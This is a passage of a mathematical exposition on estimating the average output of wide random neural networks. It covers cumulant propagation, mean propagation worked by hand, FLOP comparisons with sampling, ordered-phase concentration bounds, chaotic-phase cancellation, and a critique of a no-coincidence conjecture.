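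$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(z_i),\phi(z_j)\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,h_k^{(i)}\,h_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[z_i,z_j]^k .$$

Here $h_k^{(i)}$ is the $k$th derivative of neuron $i$'s mean activation with respect to $\mu_i$. The first derivative, $h_1$, is the average slope of the activation function over the inputs. For ReLU it equals $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the fraction of inputs that switch the neuron on. The $h_k$ are also the coefficients in a Hermite expansion of $\phi$, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian input.

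In a wide network the covariance of two different neurons is about $1/\sqrt n$, so each term of the series is smaller than the previous one by roughly that factor. For $K=2$, Wu and colleagues keep only the first term, so the new covariance is the old one times the two average slopes. Their analysis implies that the exact series would barely improve the answer on wide random networks. For larger $K$ they use a general formula that sums products of Hermite coefficients and cumulants, and drop those too small to matter at the chosen accuracy.

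ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes cumulant propagation as alternating between deduction and projection. The deduction step computes the next layer's cumulants exactly, and the projection step discards terms that are too small to justify the computation they require. In the code, the two steps happen together.

### Mean propagation by hand

The cheapest version, $K=1$, tracks the $n$ means and a single extra number $v$, the average variance of the neurons in a layer. Each layer takes four operations:

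1. Replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$.
2. Set the variance of neuron $i$ to $v$ times the sum of its squared incoming weights.
3. Treat each pre-activation as Gaussian and compute the mean $a_i$ and mean square $b_i$ of its activation.
4. Set $\mu_i=a_i$, and set $v$ to the average of $b_i-a_i^2$.

Take a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons:

$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

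The inputs have mean 0 and $v=1$. In the first layer, both pre-activations have mean 0 and variance $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$. A ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian input has mean $g(0)=0.399$ and mean square $0.5$, so its variance is $0.5-0.159=0.341$. The estimator stores the means $(0.399,\,0.399)$ and $v=0.341$, all of which are exact.

In the second layer the means become $0.399+0.399=0.798$ and $0.399-0.399=0$. Each neuron's squared weights add up to 2, so both get variance $0.682$ and standard deviation $0.826$. For the neuron that adds, $\mu/\sigma=0.966$, and the ReLU formula gives

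$$0.798\times0.833+0.826\times0.250=0.871 .$$

For the neuron that subtracts, it gives $0.826\times0.399=0.329$. The output layer would take weighted sums of these two numbers.

We can check them, because the network is small enough to solve exactly:

| Mean activation in the second layer | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that adds | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.798 |
| Neuron that subtracts | 0.329 | 0.247 | 0.178 |

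The errors have two causes. Mean propagation treats the first-layer neurons as independent, although they share an input and tend to be on together. It therefore gives both second-layer neurons the same variance, when the true variances are 1.04 and 0.32. Mean propagation also assumes that pre-activations are Gaussian. The sum of two ReLU outputs is never negative, so the second ReLU leaves the neuron that adds them unchanged, and its true mean stays at 0.798. A Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance would be negative about 17 percent of the time.

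Covariance propagation, $K=2$, mostly fixes the variances but keeps the Gaussian assumption. This improves the estimate for the neuron that subtracts but worsens it for the other one, because a wider Gaussian has even more of its weight below zero, where the true distribution has none. The Gaussian assumption is poor with two neurons per layer and much better with hundreds. Wu and colleagues likewise report that raising $K$ can make the estimate worse in narrow networks.

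### Why variances need separate treatment

The covariance series works because different neurons are only weakly correlated. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, which does not shrink with width, so every term of the series matters. For a ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian input, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, while the true value is 0.341. This is a 27 percent error in every layer, at any width.

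Higher cumulants have the same problem whenever a neuron appears in them more than once. Wu and colleagues avoid it with what they call power cumulants. They rewrite any cumulant with a repeated neuron in terms of powers of its activation. The variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[\phi(z_i)]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_i)^2]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_i)]^2,$$

and both averages are one-dimensional integrals, with closed forms for ReLU. A third-order cumulant that contains neuron $i$ twice and neuron $j$ once becomes the covariance of $\phi(z_i)^2$ with $\phi(z_j)$, minus twice the mean of $\phi(z_i)$ times the covariance of $\phi(z_i)$ with $\phi(z_j)$. Each remaining cumulant involves only different neurons, so the algorithm can safely cut its series short.

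Odd values of $K$ need one more correction. To reach a mean squared error of order $n^{-K}$, the algorithm can drop cumulants of order $K+1$ if their mean squares are of order $n^{-K}$. But the mean square of an even-order cumulant can be larger by a factor of $n$ when every neuron in it appears an even number of times. With $K=1$, these exceptions are the variances, and the estimate would fail without them. With $K=3$, they include the fourth-order cumulants that contain two neurons twice each.

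The algorithm can track just the overall size of these even-multiplicity cumulants. A random weight matrix mixes the neurons so thoroughly that, after adjusting for the size of each neuron's weights, the variances at the next layer are all nearly the same multiple of the average variance. The algorithm therefore keeps one number, the sum or average of these cumulants over all neurons. In mean propagation this number is $v$.

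To test whether these two corrections mattered, the team reran the algorithm without them. At four hidden layers, the error no longer fell as width increased, as the theory had predicted, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Storing third-order cumulants cheaply

At width 256, passing all the third-order cumulants through a weight matrix takes on the order of $256^4$ operations, or 4 billion, before one counts constant factors. Wu and colleagues save a factor of about $n$ by never writing these cumulants out. They store them as a sum of products,

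$$\kappa_{ijk}=\sum_{m=1}^{J}A_{im}B_{jm}C_{km},$$

averaged over the orderings of $i$, $j$ and $k$. To pass the sum through a layer, one multiplies the three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ by $W$, which takes about $n^2J$ operations. Each layer adds $6n$ new products to the list, so by layer $\ell$ there are $J=6n\ell$ of them. The total time for $K=3$ falls from order $n^4L$ to order $n^3L^2$. The estimate stays exactly the same.

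The factorized version is therefore faster when the network is much wider than it is deep. In a narrow, deep network, the growing list of products can take more computation than the factorization saves. A further variant, which Wu and colleagues call augmented, reduces the error somewhat by also tracking the parts of the next order of cumulants that need less computation.

### What the theorems guarantee

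Both theorems fix the number of layers $L$ and the activation functions, which must be polynomials. The weights are Gaussian with variance $2/n$, and the width $n$ goes to infinity. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

- **Theorem 5.1.** Some estimator has a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ at every output neuron, averaged over networks, and runs in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.
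- **Theorem 5.2.** If $\varepsilon^2$ is also at most of order $1/n^2$, the time can be of order $n/\varepsilon^2$.

Sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ time. The basic algorithm in Theorem 5.1 therefore matches sampling up to a constant, while the factorized algorithm in Theorem 5.2 is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$.

Both results follow from the error and running time of cumulant propagation. Its mean squared error is of order $n^{-K}$, and the basic version takes time of order $n^{K+1}$. To reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, one picks the smallest $K$ with $n^{-K}\le\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon^2$ is exactly $n^{-K}$, sampling would take time $n^{K+2}$, so the basic version is faster by a factor of $n$. But $K$ must be a whole number, and rounding it up can eliminate this advantage. The factorized version takes time $n^K$ for $K\ge3$, so it is still faster than sampling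 by a factor of $n$ in the worst case.

The proof does not cover ReLU, although the authors expect the result to extend to it. A polynomial has finitely many nonzero Hermite coefficients, so its series are finite sums. For other activation functions, the authors do not expect the infinite series to converge at any fixed width, but they expect a truncated series to become accurate as the width grows, which makes it an asymptotic series in Winer's sense. ReLU is harder still because its Hermite coefficients are singular when a neuron's variance over inputs is zero. It is also an open problem to get arbitrarily accurate estimates for a network of fixed width.

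The theorems also don't involve a network's phase, because a phase describes what happens as depth grows, and here the depth is fixed while the width grows. The weight variance of 2 enters the proof only as a factor of $2/n$ for each pair of weights averaged over, and replacing the 2 with another constant changes only the constants in the final bounds. Wu and colleagues introduce the problem with weight variance $c/n$ for any constant $c$. So a similar guarantee should hold for networks on either side of the critical line, with constants that may grow very quickly with depth.

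The theorem applies even to networks whose signal grows rapidly with depth, such as one that uses the squaring function $\phi(z)=z^2$. With a weight variance of 2, the signal sizes at the first four layers are 2, 24, 3,456 and about 72 million. No phase diagram with a steady signal applies to this network, but the theorem does, because these numbers are constants at any fixed depth.

### Experiments at width 256

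Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They used five random networks for each width and varied the depth by stopping each network after different numbers of layers. They counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) each method used.

The compute needed for cumulant propagation rises steeply with $K$. The table applies the paper's operation counts to a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, keeping the two largest terms of each count. One run of this network takes about 655,000 FLOPs, counting both the multiplications and the additions that go with them.

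| Version | Leading FLOPs | Approximate cost in runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| $K=1$ | $4n^2L+66nL$ | 2 |
| $K=2$ | $7n^3L+26n^2L$ | 730 |
| $K=3$, basic | $\tfrac73n^4L+252n^3L$ | 87,000 |
| $K=3$, factorized | $30n^3L^2+39n^3L$ | 16,000 |
| $K=4$, factorized | $24n^4L^2+\tfrac{79}{3}n^4L$ | 3.2 million |

With equal compute, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. With one hidden layer, the method is exact, so the comparison doesn't apply.

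Cumulant propagation has less of an advantage over sampling when measured by actual running time. On Nvidia B200 GPUs, it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse than the FLOP counts suggest, and ARC acknowledges that it often loses. The code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run in unoptimized plain Python. It also computes symmetric cumulants more than once, which the FLOP counts leave out. Better software might fix both problems, but so far the large gains are in FLOP counts rather than running time.

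In wide networks with four hidden layers, the error also fell with width at close to the predicted rate, $n^{-K}$. This is useful evidence for ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

None of these experiments tests the ordered phase, and hardly any leave the critical line. The ReLU networks use He initialization, so they are critical. Wu and colleagues also ran tanh networks with a weight variance of 2.025 and a bias variance of 0.111, chosen to make them critical too. (They added biases because a tanh network without them has an average output of exactly zero, by symmetry.) A third set used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with weights scaled to keep the signal size at 1. For these networks, $\chi_1$ is about 1.07, which is slightly chaotic, and the correlation between inputs would eventually settle near 0.76. But after twelve layers, a small squared distance has grown only about 2.3-fold,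 and the correlation between two unrelated inputs has reached only about 0.65. The results for tanh and GELU resembled those for ReLU, which shows that the method works with other activation functions, but none of these networks is deep inside the ordered or chaotic phase.

The tanh and GELU runs raise a small question about what counts as mechanistic. The averages of these functions have no convenient closed form, so the code evaluates each function at 100 fixed points and combines the values. The paper acknowledges that this is arguably not "sample-free" and leaves the matter to future work. This step is used only for integrals over one variable and doesn't run any inputs through the network.

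### Error grows with depth

For a fixed $K$, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalized error is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K},$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. They base the dependence on depth on a heuristic analysis, and they tested it at width 256. As the number of hidden layers rose to 12, the measured error came to follow $L^K$ roughly. This covers a short range of depths, all of them less than a twentieth of the width, and only critical networks. It is not strong evidence about networks with hundreds of layers.

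The conjecture does explain why the highest order fails first. The factorized algorithm takes time of order $L^2n^K$ and one run takes order $Ln^2$, so it costs as much as about $Ln^{K-2}$ samples. Multiplying that by the conjectured error gives its variance-normalized error relative to sampling at the same cost:

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K}\times Ln^{K-2}=\frac{L^{K+1}}{n^2},$$

apart from constants. Cumulant propagation wins when $L^{K+1}$ is well below $n^2$, which is 65,536 at width 256. With four hidden layers and $K=4$, $L^{K+1}$ is 1,024, which leaves plenty of room. With eight it is 32,768, only half of $n^2$, and the constants are easily large enough to reverse the result. With $K=3$ it is still 4,096.

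If depth grows in proportion to width, the error bound on cumulant propagation stops falling as networks get larger, while the computation it requires keeps rising. Sampling does not have this limitation. ARC lists the case of proportional depth and width as unsolved. It believes that some sample-free algorithm can avoid the growth with depth, but has not produced one.

### How an error in the means passes through a layer

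How the error changes with depth depends on how much error each layer adds and how later layers change that error. A short calculation for wide random networks shows that a chaotic network does not magnify an estimator's errors in the means, even though it magnifies small differences between inputs.

Let $\mu_i$ be the mean over inputs of neuron $i$'s pre-activation, and suppose that the estimator has this mean wrong by a small amount $\delta_i$. By the split in the last section, the means vary across neurons with variance $qc$, where $q$ is the signal size and $c$ is the correlation between two independent inputs at this layer. Each neuron also varies over inputs with variance $s^2=q(1-c)$. Its mean activation is

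$$A(\mu_i)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\phi(\mu_i+s\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian. The error in this mean activation is about $A'(\mu_i)\,\delta_i$. Neuron $j$ of the next layer then inherits the error

$$\delta'_j=\sum_i W_{ji}\,A'(\mu_i)\,\delta_i .$$

The new weights are independent of the old errors and have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. If the size of a neuron's error is unrelated to its mean, averaging over the weights gives

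$$\mathbb{E}[\delta'^2]=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[A'(\mu)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta^2].$$

Now $A'(\mu)$ is the average slope $\phi'$ over inputs. Its square is the product of two such averages, which one can take over two independent inputs. Let $u$ and $v$ be the same neuron's pre-activations for those inputs. They share the mean $\mu$ and differ in everything else, so their correlation across neurons is $c$, and

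$$\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[A'(\mu)^2\big]=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(u)\,\phi'(v)\big]=C'(c).$$

The last equality comes from differentiating the correlation map while the signal size is steady. The error gain, meaning the factor that multiplies the squared error at each layer, is therefore the slope of the correlation map at the network's current correlation. The slope at $c=1$, which is $\chi_1$, instead measures the effect of moving one input slightly, which depends on the slope of each activation function at that input. Moving a mean shifts the neuron for all inputs at once, so the effect depends on the activation function's slope averaged over inputs.

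For a single input, the slope of a ReLU is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The slope for the mean is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the fraction of inputs that turn the neuron on. In the two-neuron example, the neuron that subtracts is on for half of the assumed Gaussian, so an error of 0.01 in its mean becomes an error of 0.005 after the nonlinearity.

The correlation map is a power series in $c$ with no negative coefficients, so its slope $C'(c)$ never decreases as $c$ goes from 0 to 1. The error gain is therefore at most $\chi_1$, and it can be below 1 even when $\chi_1$ is above 1. The table gives the error gain for the three erf networks of the last section and for ReLU with He initialization. The last column is the factor by which a layer multiplies the spread once the correlation has settled.

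| Network | $\chi_1$ | Error gain at $c=0$ | Error gain at final $c$ | Spread factor at final $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered erf | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Critical erf | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Chaotic erf | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Critical ReLU | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

In the chaotic network, each layer increases a small squared difference between inputs by 14 percent but reduces a squared error in the means by at least 9 percent. This is not specific to the example, because a stable final correlation below 1 requires the map's slope at that correlation to be at most 1.

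The comparison with sampling also depends on the spread, which one layer multiplies by

$$\frac{1-C(c)}{1-c},$$

which is the average slope of the map between $c$ and 1. Since the slope never decreases along the way, this average is at least $C'(c)$. An old error in the means therefore shrinks at least as fast as the spread, and its variance-normalized size cannot grow in any of the three phases. In the critical ReLU network, for example, the step from a correlation of 0.318 to 0.494 multiplies the squared error by 0.60 and the spread by 0.74.

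This result assumes that the errors are small, that the layers are wide, and that each layer's weights are independent of the errors that reach it. The last assumption can fail in a trained network. The result also tracks only the means, and treats any effect of a wrong variance or covariance on them as a new error. The means seem to be the right quantity to track in deep networks. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) found that, in 32-layer ReLU networks, resetting only the means to their true values at every layer removed most of the accumulated error.

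If inherited errors cannot grow relative to the spread, the growth with depth that Wu and colleagues measured must come from the errors each layer adds. For $K=1$, adding the same amount at every layer would be enough to produce an error proportional to $L$. For higher $K$ the measured growth is faster, so either later layers add more error relative to the spread, or the errors from different layers tend to point in the same direction.

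## Concentration in the ordered phase

In wide ordered networks, the inputs to later neurons concentrate, as Winer's premise about vanishing gradients requires. The linearization error and the spread both shrink, so whether a mechanistic estimator gains an advantage depends on their relative size.

### Small gradients force a small spread

Let $f$ be a function of independent standard Gaussian inputs $g$. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality is

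$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(g)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(g)\|^2 ,$$

so the spread is at most the mean squared gradient. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive it by mixing $g$ with an independent copy $g'$. The mixture $g_t=t\,g+\sqrt{1-t^2}\,g'$ has correlation $t$ with $g$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(g)=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(g)\cdot\nabla f(g_t)\big]\,dt .$$

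The average product of the two gradients is never larger than the average squared gradient, which gives the inequality.

For random networks, this follows from the correlation map. Let $C_L(t)$ be the result of applying the map $L$ times to an input correlation of $t$. In the erf examples, where the signal size is 1, averaging the integrand over the weights gives the slope of $C_L$ at $t$. The expected spread is the average of that slope between 0 and 1, and the mean squared gradient is the slope at 1, which is $\chi_1^L$. The slope never decreases between 0 and 1, so the expected spread is at most the mean squared gradient.

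The table applies this to the ordered erf network, which has a weight variance of 1.2 and $\chi_1=0.68$.

| Hidden layers | Spread | Mean squared gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.218 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 0.00025 | 0.00049 | 1.94 |
| 32 | $2.6\times10^{-6}$ | $5.1\times10^{-6}$ | 1.94 |

After 32 layers, the output's standard deviation over random inputs is 0.0016, while the average output is typically about 1 in magnitude. A single forward pass therefore estimates the average to within about 0.2 percent.

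Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, use the square root of the ratio in the last column to measure how far a network is from linear. A linear function scores 1. The ordered network levels off at about 1.4. After 50 layers, the critical erf example reaches 4.3 and the chaotic one reaches 38.

The later layers of the ordered network add almost no nonlinearity, but the network as a whole is not linear. Expanding $C_L(t)$ in powers of $t$ splits the spread by polynomial degree, and the coefficient of $t$ is the part that is linear in the inputs. That part makes up 72 percent of the spread after four layers and 63 percent after 32, and the rest is nonlinear.

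### A stronger bound that is harder to use

A function has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ if its output never changes by more than $\Lambda$ times the change in its input. For such a function, Gaussian concentration gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(g)-\mathbb{E}f(g)|\ge r\big)\;\le\;2\,e^{-r^2/(2\Lambda^2)} .$$

Bandeira and colleagues prove it by applying a version of the same identity to the covariance of $f$ and $e^{\lambda f}$. This limits the average of $e^{\lambda f}$, so large values of $f$ must be rare, because each one adds so much to that average.

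If the gradient of the 32-layer network never exceeded its root-mean-square value of 0.0023, the chance of an output being more than 0.01 from the average would be at most 1 in 9,000. The Poincaré inequality alone guarantees only that this chance is at most 5 percent.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the largest gradient anywhere, which can't be inferred from typical gradients. The simplest upper bound on it multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. A wide Gaussian matrix with a weight variance of 1.2 stretches some direction by about 2.19, and the steepest slope of erf is 1.13. The bound therefore grows by a factor of about 2.5 per layer, even though the network's typical gradient shrinks. The Poincaré inequality is enough for the average over inputs, because that average depends on typical behavior, but it may not be enough for rare failures.

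### Replacing a neuron with its tangent line

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian over inputs, with mean $m$ and a small variance $s^2$. The tangent line at $m$ has average $\phi(m)$. The true average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]=\phi(m)+\tfrac12\phi''(m)\,s^2+\cdots,$$

so linearizing shifts the mean by about $\phi''(m)s^2/2$, and its squared error is proportional to $s^4$. The variance of the activation is about $\phi'(m)^2s^2$, and Monte Carlo with $N$ samples divides that by $N$. To match the tangent line, sampling needs

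$$N\approx\frac{4\,\phi'(m)^2}{\phi''(m)^2\,s^2}$$

runs, which grows like $1/s^2$.

For an erf neuron with $m=1$ and $s^2=10^{-6}$, the slope at $m$ is 0.415 and the second derivative is $-0.830$. The tangent-line estimate of the mean is off by $4.15\times10^{-7}$, a squared error of $1.7\times10^{-13}$. One sample has a variance of $1.7\times10^{-7}$, so sampling needs a million runs to match that accuracy. This is the best case for Winer's premise, because the error of the linear approximation shrinks faster than the spread.

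ReLU benefits less. Its tangent line is almost exact for a neuron that stays on or off for nearly every input, but it fails for a neuron whose mean is within about $s$ of zero, where the function bends sharply. The share of such neurons is proportional to $s$, so the squared error averaged over a layer is of order $s^3$. Sampling can match that error with only about $1/s$ runs, up to a constant factor. If $s^2$ is a millionth of the signal size, this is about 11,000 runs.

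### Early errors last

These figures are for an estimator that is given $m$. In a deep network, the estimator must compute $m$ from the previous layers, and the signal has not yet concentrated in the first few. In the ordered erf network, the variance of a neuron over inputs is 1 at the first layer, and 0.56, 0.33 and 0.20 at the next three. It takes about 35 layers to fall to $10^{-6}$.

Any error the estimator makes in those early layers passes through all the later ones, where each layer eventually multiplies both the squared error and the spread by about 0.68. An error present after four layers therefore loses only about 13 percent of its variance-normalized size, however many layers follow.

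Suppose that after four layers an estimator's squared error is 1 percent of the spread, which makes it as accurate as 100 samples. Its typical error is 0.036. If the remaining layers add no errors of their own, the typical error after 32 layers is 0.00015, about 240 times smaller. But the spread has shrunk almost as much as the squared error, so the estimate is still only as accurate as about 115 samples. Almost all of the improvement comes from the network shrinking the spread, which reduces the error of sampling too.

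Linearizing the later layers adds further errors, though these form a shrinking series. By the same averaging over weights that gave the error gain, replacing one layer's activations with tangent lines adds a squared error of about

$$\tfrac14\,C''(1)\,(1-c)^2 .$$

In the ordered example this is about $0.2\,(1-c)$ of the next layer's spread. If every layer from some point on is treated as linear, the total variance-normalized error is between 0.6 and 7 times $1-c$ at that point. The factor is 0.6 if errors from different layers are unrelated and 7 if they all point in the same direction. Starting after layer 20 gives an estimate as accurate as somewhere between 600 and 6,000 samples, provided the means at that layer are exact. Each tenfold gain in accuracy requires starting about six layers later.

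Mean propagation removes most of this error because its Gaussian averages include the $\phi''(m)s^2/2$ term. In a late layer, the remaining error comes mainly from slightly inaccurate variances. If the layer is wide, they are off by a small fraction of $s^2$, which is already small. Measured relative to the spread, nearly all of mean propagation's error should come from the first few layers.

An ordered network therefore behaves like a shallow network followed by a nearly linear map. Whether its behavior can be estimated faster than by sampling depends on the shallow part, for which Wu and colleagues' fixed-depth results are relevant. For any fixed order of cumulants, the advantage over sampling in the shallow part comes from width.

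A mechanistic estimator can be faster than plain Monte Carlo by a factor that grows with depth, but this advantage disappears against a sampler that also does less work in the later layers. The estimator could track covariances and higher cumulants through the early layers only, then switch to mean propagation, which takes much less computation. Plain Monte Carlo runs every sample through the whole network. The better sampler runs its inputs through the early layers, averages the activations there, and passes that average through the rest of the network once.

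How much concentration helps depends on how error is measured. In absolute error, sampling and the mechanistic estimator both improve with every layer, and even one run is accurate enough for most purposes. The same is true of error relative to the average output, because that average stays close to 1 in size. Variance-normalized error, by contrast, barely changes with depth, and the mechanistic estimator keeps whatever advantage it had over sampling in the shallow layers. Estimating zero, which Winer suggests for exploding gradients, does very badly here, with a variance-normalized error of about 380,000 after 32 layers.

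### Evidence from experiments

Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) made the closest measurements of linearization in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*. They fed Gaussian noise through deep random networks and replaced each neuron's activation function with the best-fitting straight line. In their two ReLU architectures without skip connections or batch normalization, the replacement became fairly accurate after layer 10 and almost perfect after layer 25. They conclude that a network that is nearly linear beyond depth $k$ has roughly the capacity of one with depth $k+1$.

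This supports the picture of a shallow network followed by a linear map. But plain ReLU networks without biases are critical, so these results don't test the faster concentration of the ordered phase. Philipp and colleagues also divide the error by the whole signal, including its mean, so their measure falls as the signal concentrates, even if the linear fit doesn't improve relative to the signal's spread. They also found that the ReLU networks became less linear early in training.

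Most experiments on ordered networks have been about training, and Hayou and colleagues found that it goes badly even at 30 layers. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) traces the problem to the same convergence that makes sampling easy. When different inputs give nearly the same output, some of the differences between training examples take exponentially long to learn.

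Philipp and Carbonell found a similar pattern in 750 randomly chosen architectures. Every network whose typical output was more than 1,000 times its standard deviation over inputs ended up with a high test error. The ordered erf example passes that threshold at about 35 layers.

No published experiment appears to compare a mechanistic estimator with sampling on an ordered network. Such a comparison would be easy to run, because Wu and colleagues already handle biases by adding them to the estimated means. One could take their tanh networks, lower the weight variance until $\chi_1$ is well below 1, and measure the error at depths from 4 to 32. The variance-normalized error kept growing with depth in their critical networks, but it should level off after roughly ten layers in an ordered network whose width is much larger than its depth.

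## Cancellation and forgetting in the chaotic phase

Averages in the chaotic phase barely depend on the early layers, which is a reason to think they are tractable. This is a better reason than Winer's premise that exponentially many regions of input space have unrelated outputs that cancel, which would make answering zero more accurate than sampling until the computing budget becomes exponential. The number of regions does grow with depth, but in most chaotic networks their outputs don't cancel.

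### Why more regions may not help

Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. In the chaotic phase, the circle's image became more tangled with each layer, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth. In the chaotic erf example, 100 layers stretch small distances by a factor of about 665. The arcs of the circle over which the output stays roughly constant shrink by the same factor.

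Suppose the inputs fall into $R$ equal regions, the output has mean square $q$ in each, and the outputs of any two regions have correlation $\rho$. The mean square of the overall average is then

$$q\left(\frac1R+\Big(1-\frac1R\Big)\rho\right).$$

Winer takes $\rho$ to be zero, which leaves $q/R$. If $\rho$ is positive, the average's typical size approaches $\sqrt{q\rho}$ instead of zero as the number of regions grows. In a deep chaotic network, $\rho$ equals $c^*$, which is positive whenever the network has biases.

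Guessing zero, with its variance-normalized error of $c^*/(1-c^*)$, therefore beats $N$ samples only if

$$N<\frac{1-c^*}{c^*}.$$

For the chaotic erf network, the right-hand side is about 0.86, so an estimate of zero is less accurate than a single run of the network. Adding layers doesn't change this.

An estimate of zero matches more samples when the biases are smaller. If the bias variance is lowered from 0.071 to 0.01 and the weights are raised to keep the signal size at 1, zero is as accurate as about 8 samples. At a bias variance of 0.001, it is as accurate as about 86. Poole and colleagues describe a regime of large weights in which $c^*$ falls to 0. For erf, $c^*$ is then about $2.75\,\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$, so zero matches a million samples only if the weight variance is nearly three million times the bias variance. The number of samples needed to beat zero depends on this ratio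 and does not grow exponentially with depth.

### Networks that look like random functions

Without biases, cancellation depends on the activation function. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out which activations give a wide random network nearly independent outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson set the weight variance to $1/\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian, so that a signal of size 1 keeps its size. They call this tuning critical, but it fixes only the signal size, and the network can still be chaotic.

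Their proof writes the correlation map as a power series,

$$C(c)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]}\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{h_k^2}{k!}\,c^k ,$$

where the $h_k$ are the Hermite coefficients of $\phi$. Since $h_0$ is the mean activation, the map starts at

$$C(0)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]}.$$

If the mean activation is zero, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated. The series has no negative coefficients and equals 1 at $c=1$, so for a nonlinear activation its slope at 0 is below 1. Any correlation between two inputs then decays exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. If the mean activation is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value.

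Tanh passes this test. ReLU and GELU fail it, but subtracting a constant from either makes its mean zero. For ReLU the constant is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. With a weight variance of 2.93, the shifted ReLU has $\chi_1=1.47$, which makes it far more chaotic than the erf example, and its $c^*$ is 0.

Bias-free tanh and erf networks are a trivial case because their average is exactly zero by symmetry. Shifted-ReLU networks need not have zero average, so they are a proper test of the cancellation argument, which holds for them in the infinite-width limit.

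At finite width, Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem still leaves a dependence of order $1/n$ between outputs, and they note that making it exponentially small may require an exponentially large width. For a shifted-ReLU network of moderate depth, the square of the average output is roughly $2/n$ when averaged over the weights. Guessing that the average output is zero is then about as accurate as estimating it from $n/2$ samples, or around 130 at width 256.

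Part of this remaining average arises because the sum of squared incoming weights differs between neurons. If a neuron's sum is 5 percent larger than usual, its pre-activation varies more, and its mean activation is about 0.01 instead of 0. Mean propagation computes this shift from the weights. So at a budget of a few hundred runs, the way to beat sampling is to examine the weights, even though the network looks like a random function when you compare pairs of outputs.

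The shifted ReLU is also sensitive to signal size. Its mean is zero only for signals of size exactly 1, and a signal that starts slightly larger keeps growing. One that starts 10 percent too large diverges within about a hundred layers.

### When enumeration pays

A function with no structure at all leaves an estimator nothing to do except check inputs one by one. Suppose there are $R$ possible inputs, with independent outputs of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. An estimator that checks $m$ of them, adds up the results and divides by $R$, as in the Alignment Research Center's prime-factor example, has an expected squared error of

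$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\Big(1-\frac mR\Big).$$

Sampling with $m$ runs has an error of $\sigma^2/m$. If $m$ is a thousandth of $R$, the first estimator's error is about a thousand times smaller, but it is only 0.1 percent below the error of guessing zero. Enumeration helps noticeably only when $m$ is a sizable fraction of $R$. At $m=R/2$, the first estimator has half the error of guessing zero, and sampling has four times the first estimator's error, or twice if it never repeats an input. Reaching $m=R/2$ takes about half a billion runs with 30 input bits and is infeasible with 256.

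Dunbar and Aaronson had a related reason to be interested in random-looking networks, which was ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture. According to the conjecture, whenever a circuit has a property that random circuits almost never have, there is a short explanation that an efficient program can check, and the program accepts no explanation for 99 percent of random circuits. If this is true, circuits with rare behavior have detectable structure. ARC stated the conjecture for random reversible circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and a depth proportional to $\log n$. In their version, the property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made up of $+1$s and $-1$s gives an output whose entries are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

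As written, the property of having no all-negative output seems too common. Each output entry is negative with probability one half, independently of the others, so a given input produces an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$. Over $2^n$ inputs, the expected number of such outputs is one. If the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, about 37 percent of networks have the property, and a program can't accept all of those while rejecting 99 percent of networks. Defining the property on only half of the output entries would make it extremely rare and repair the statement.

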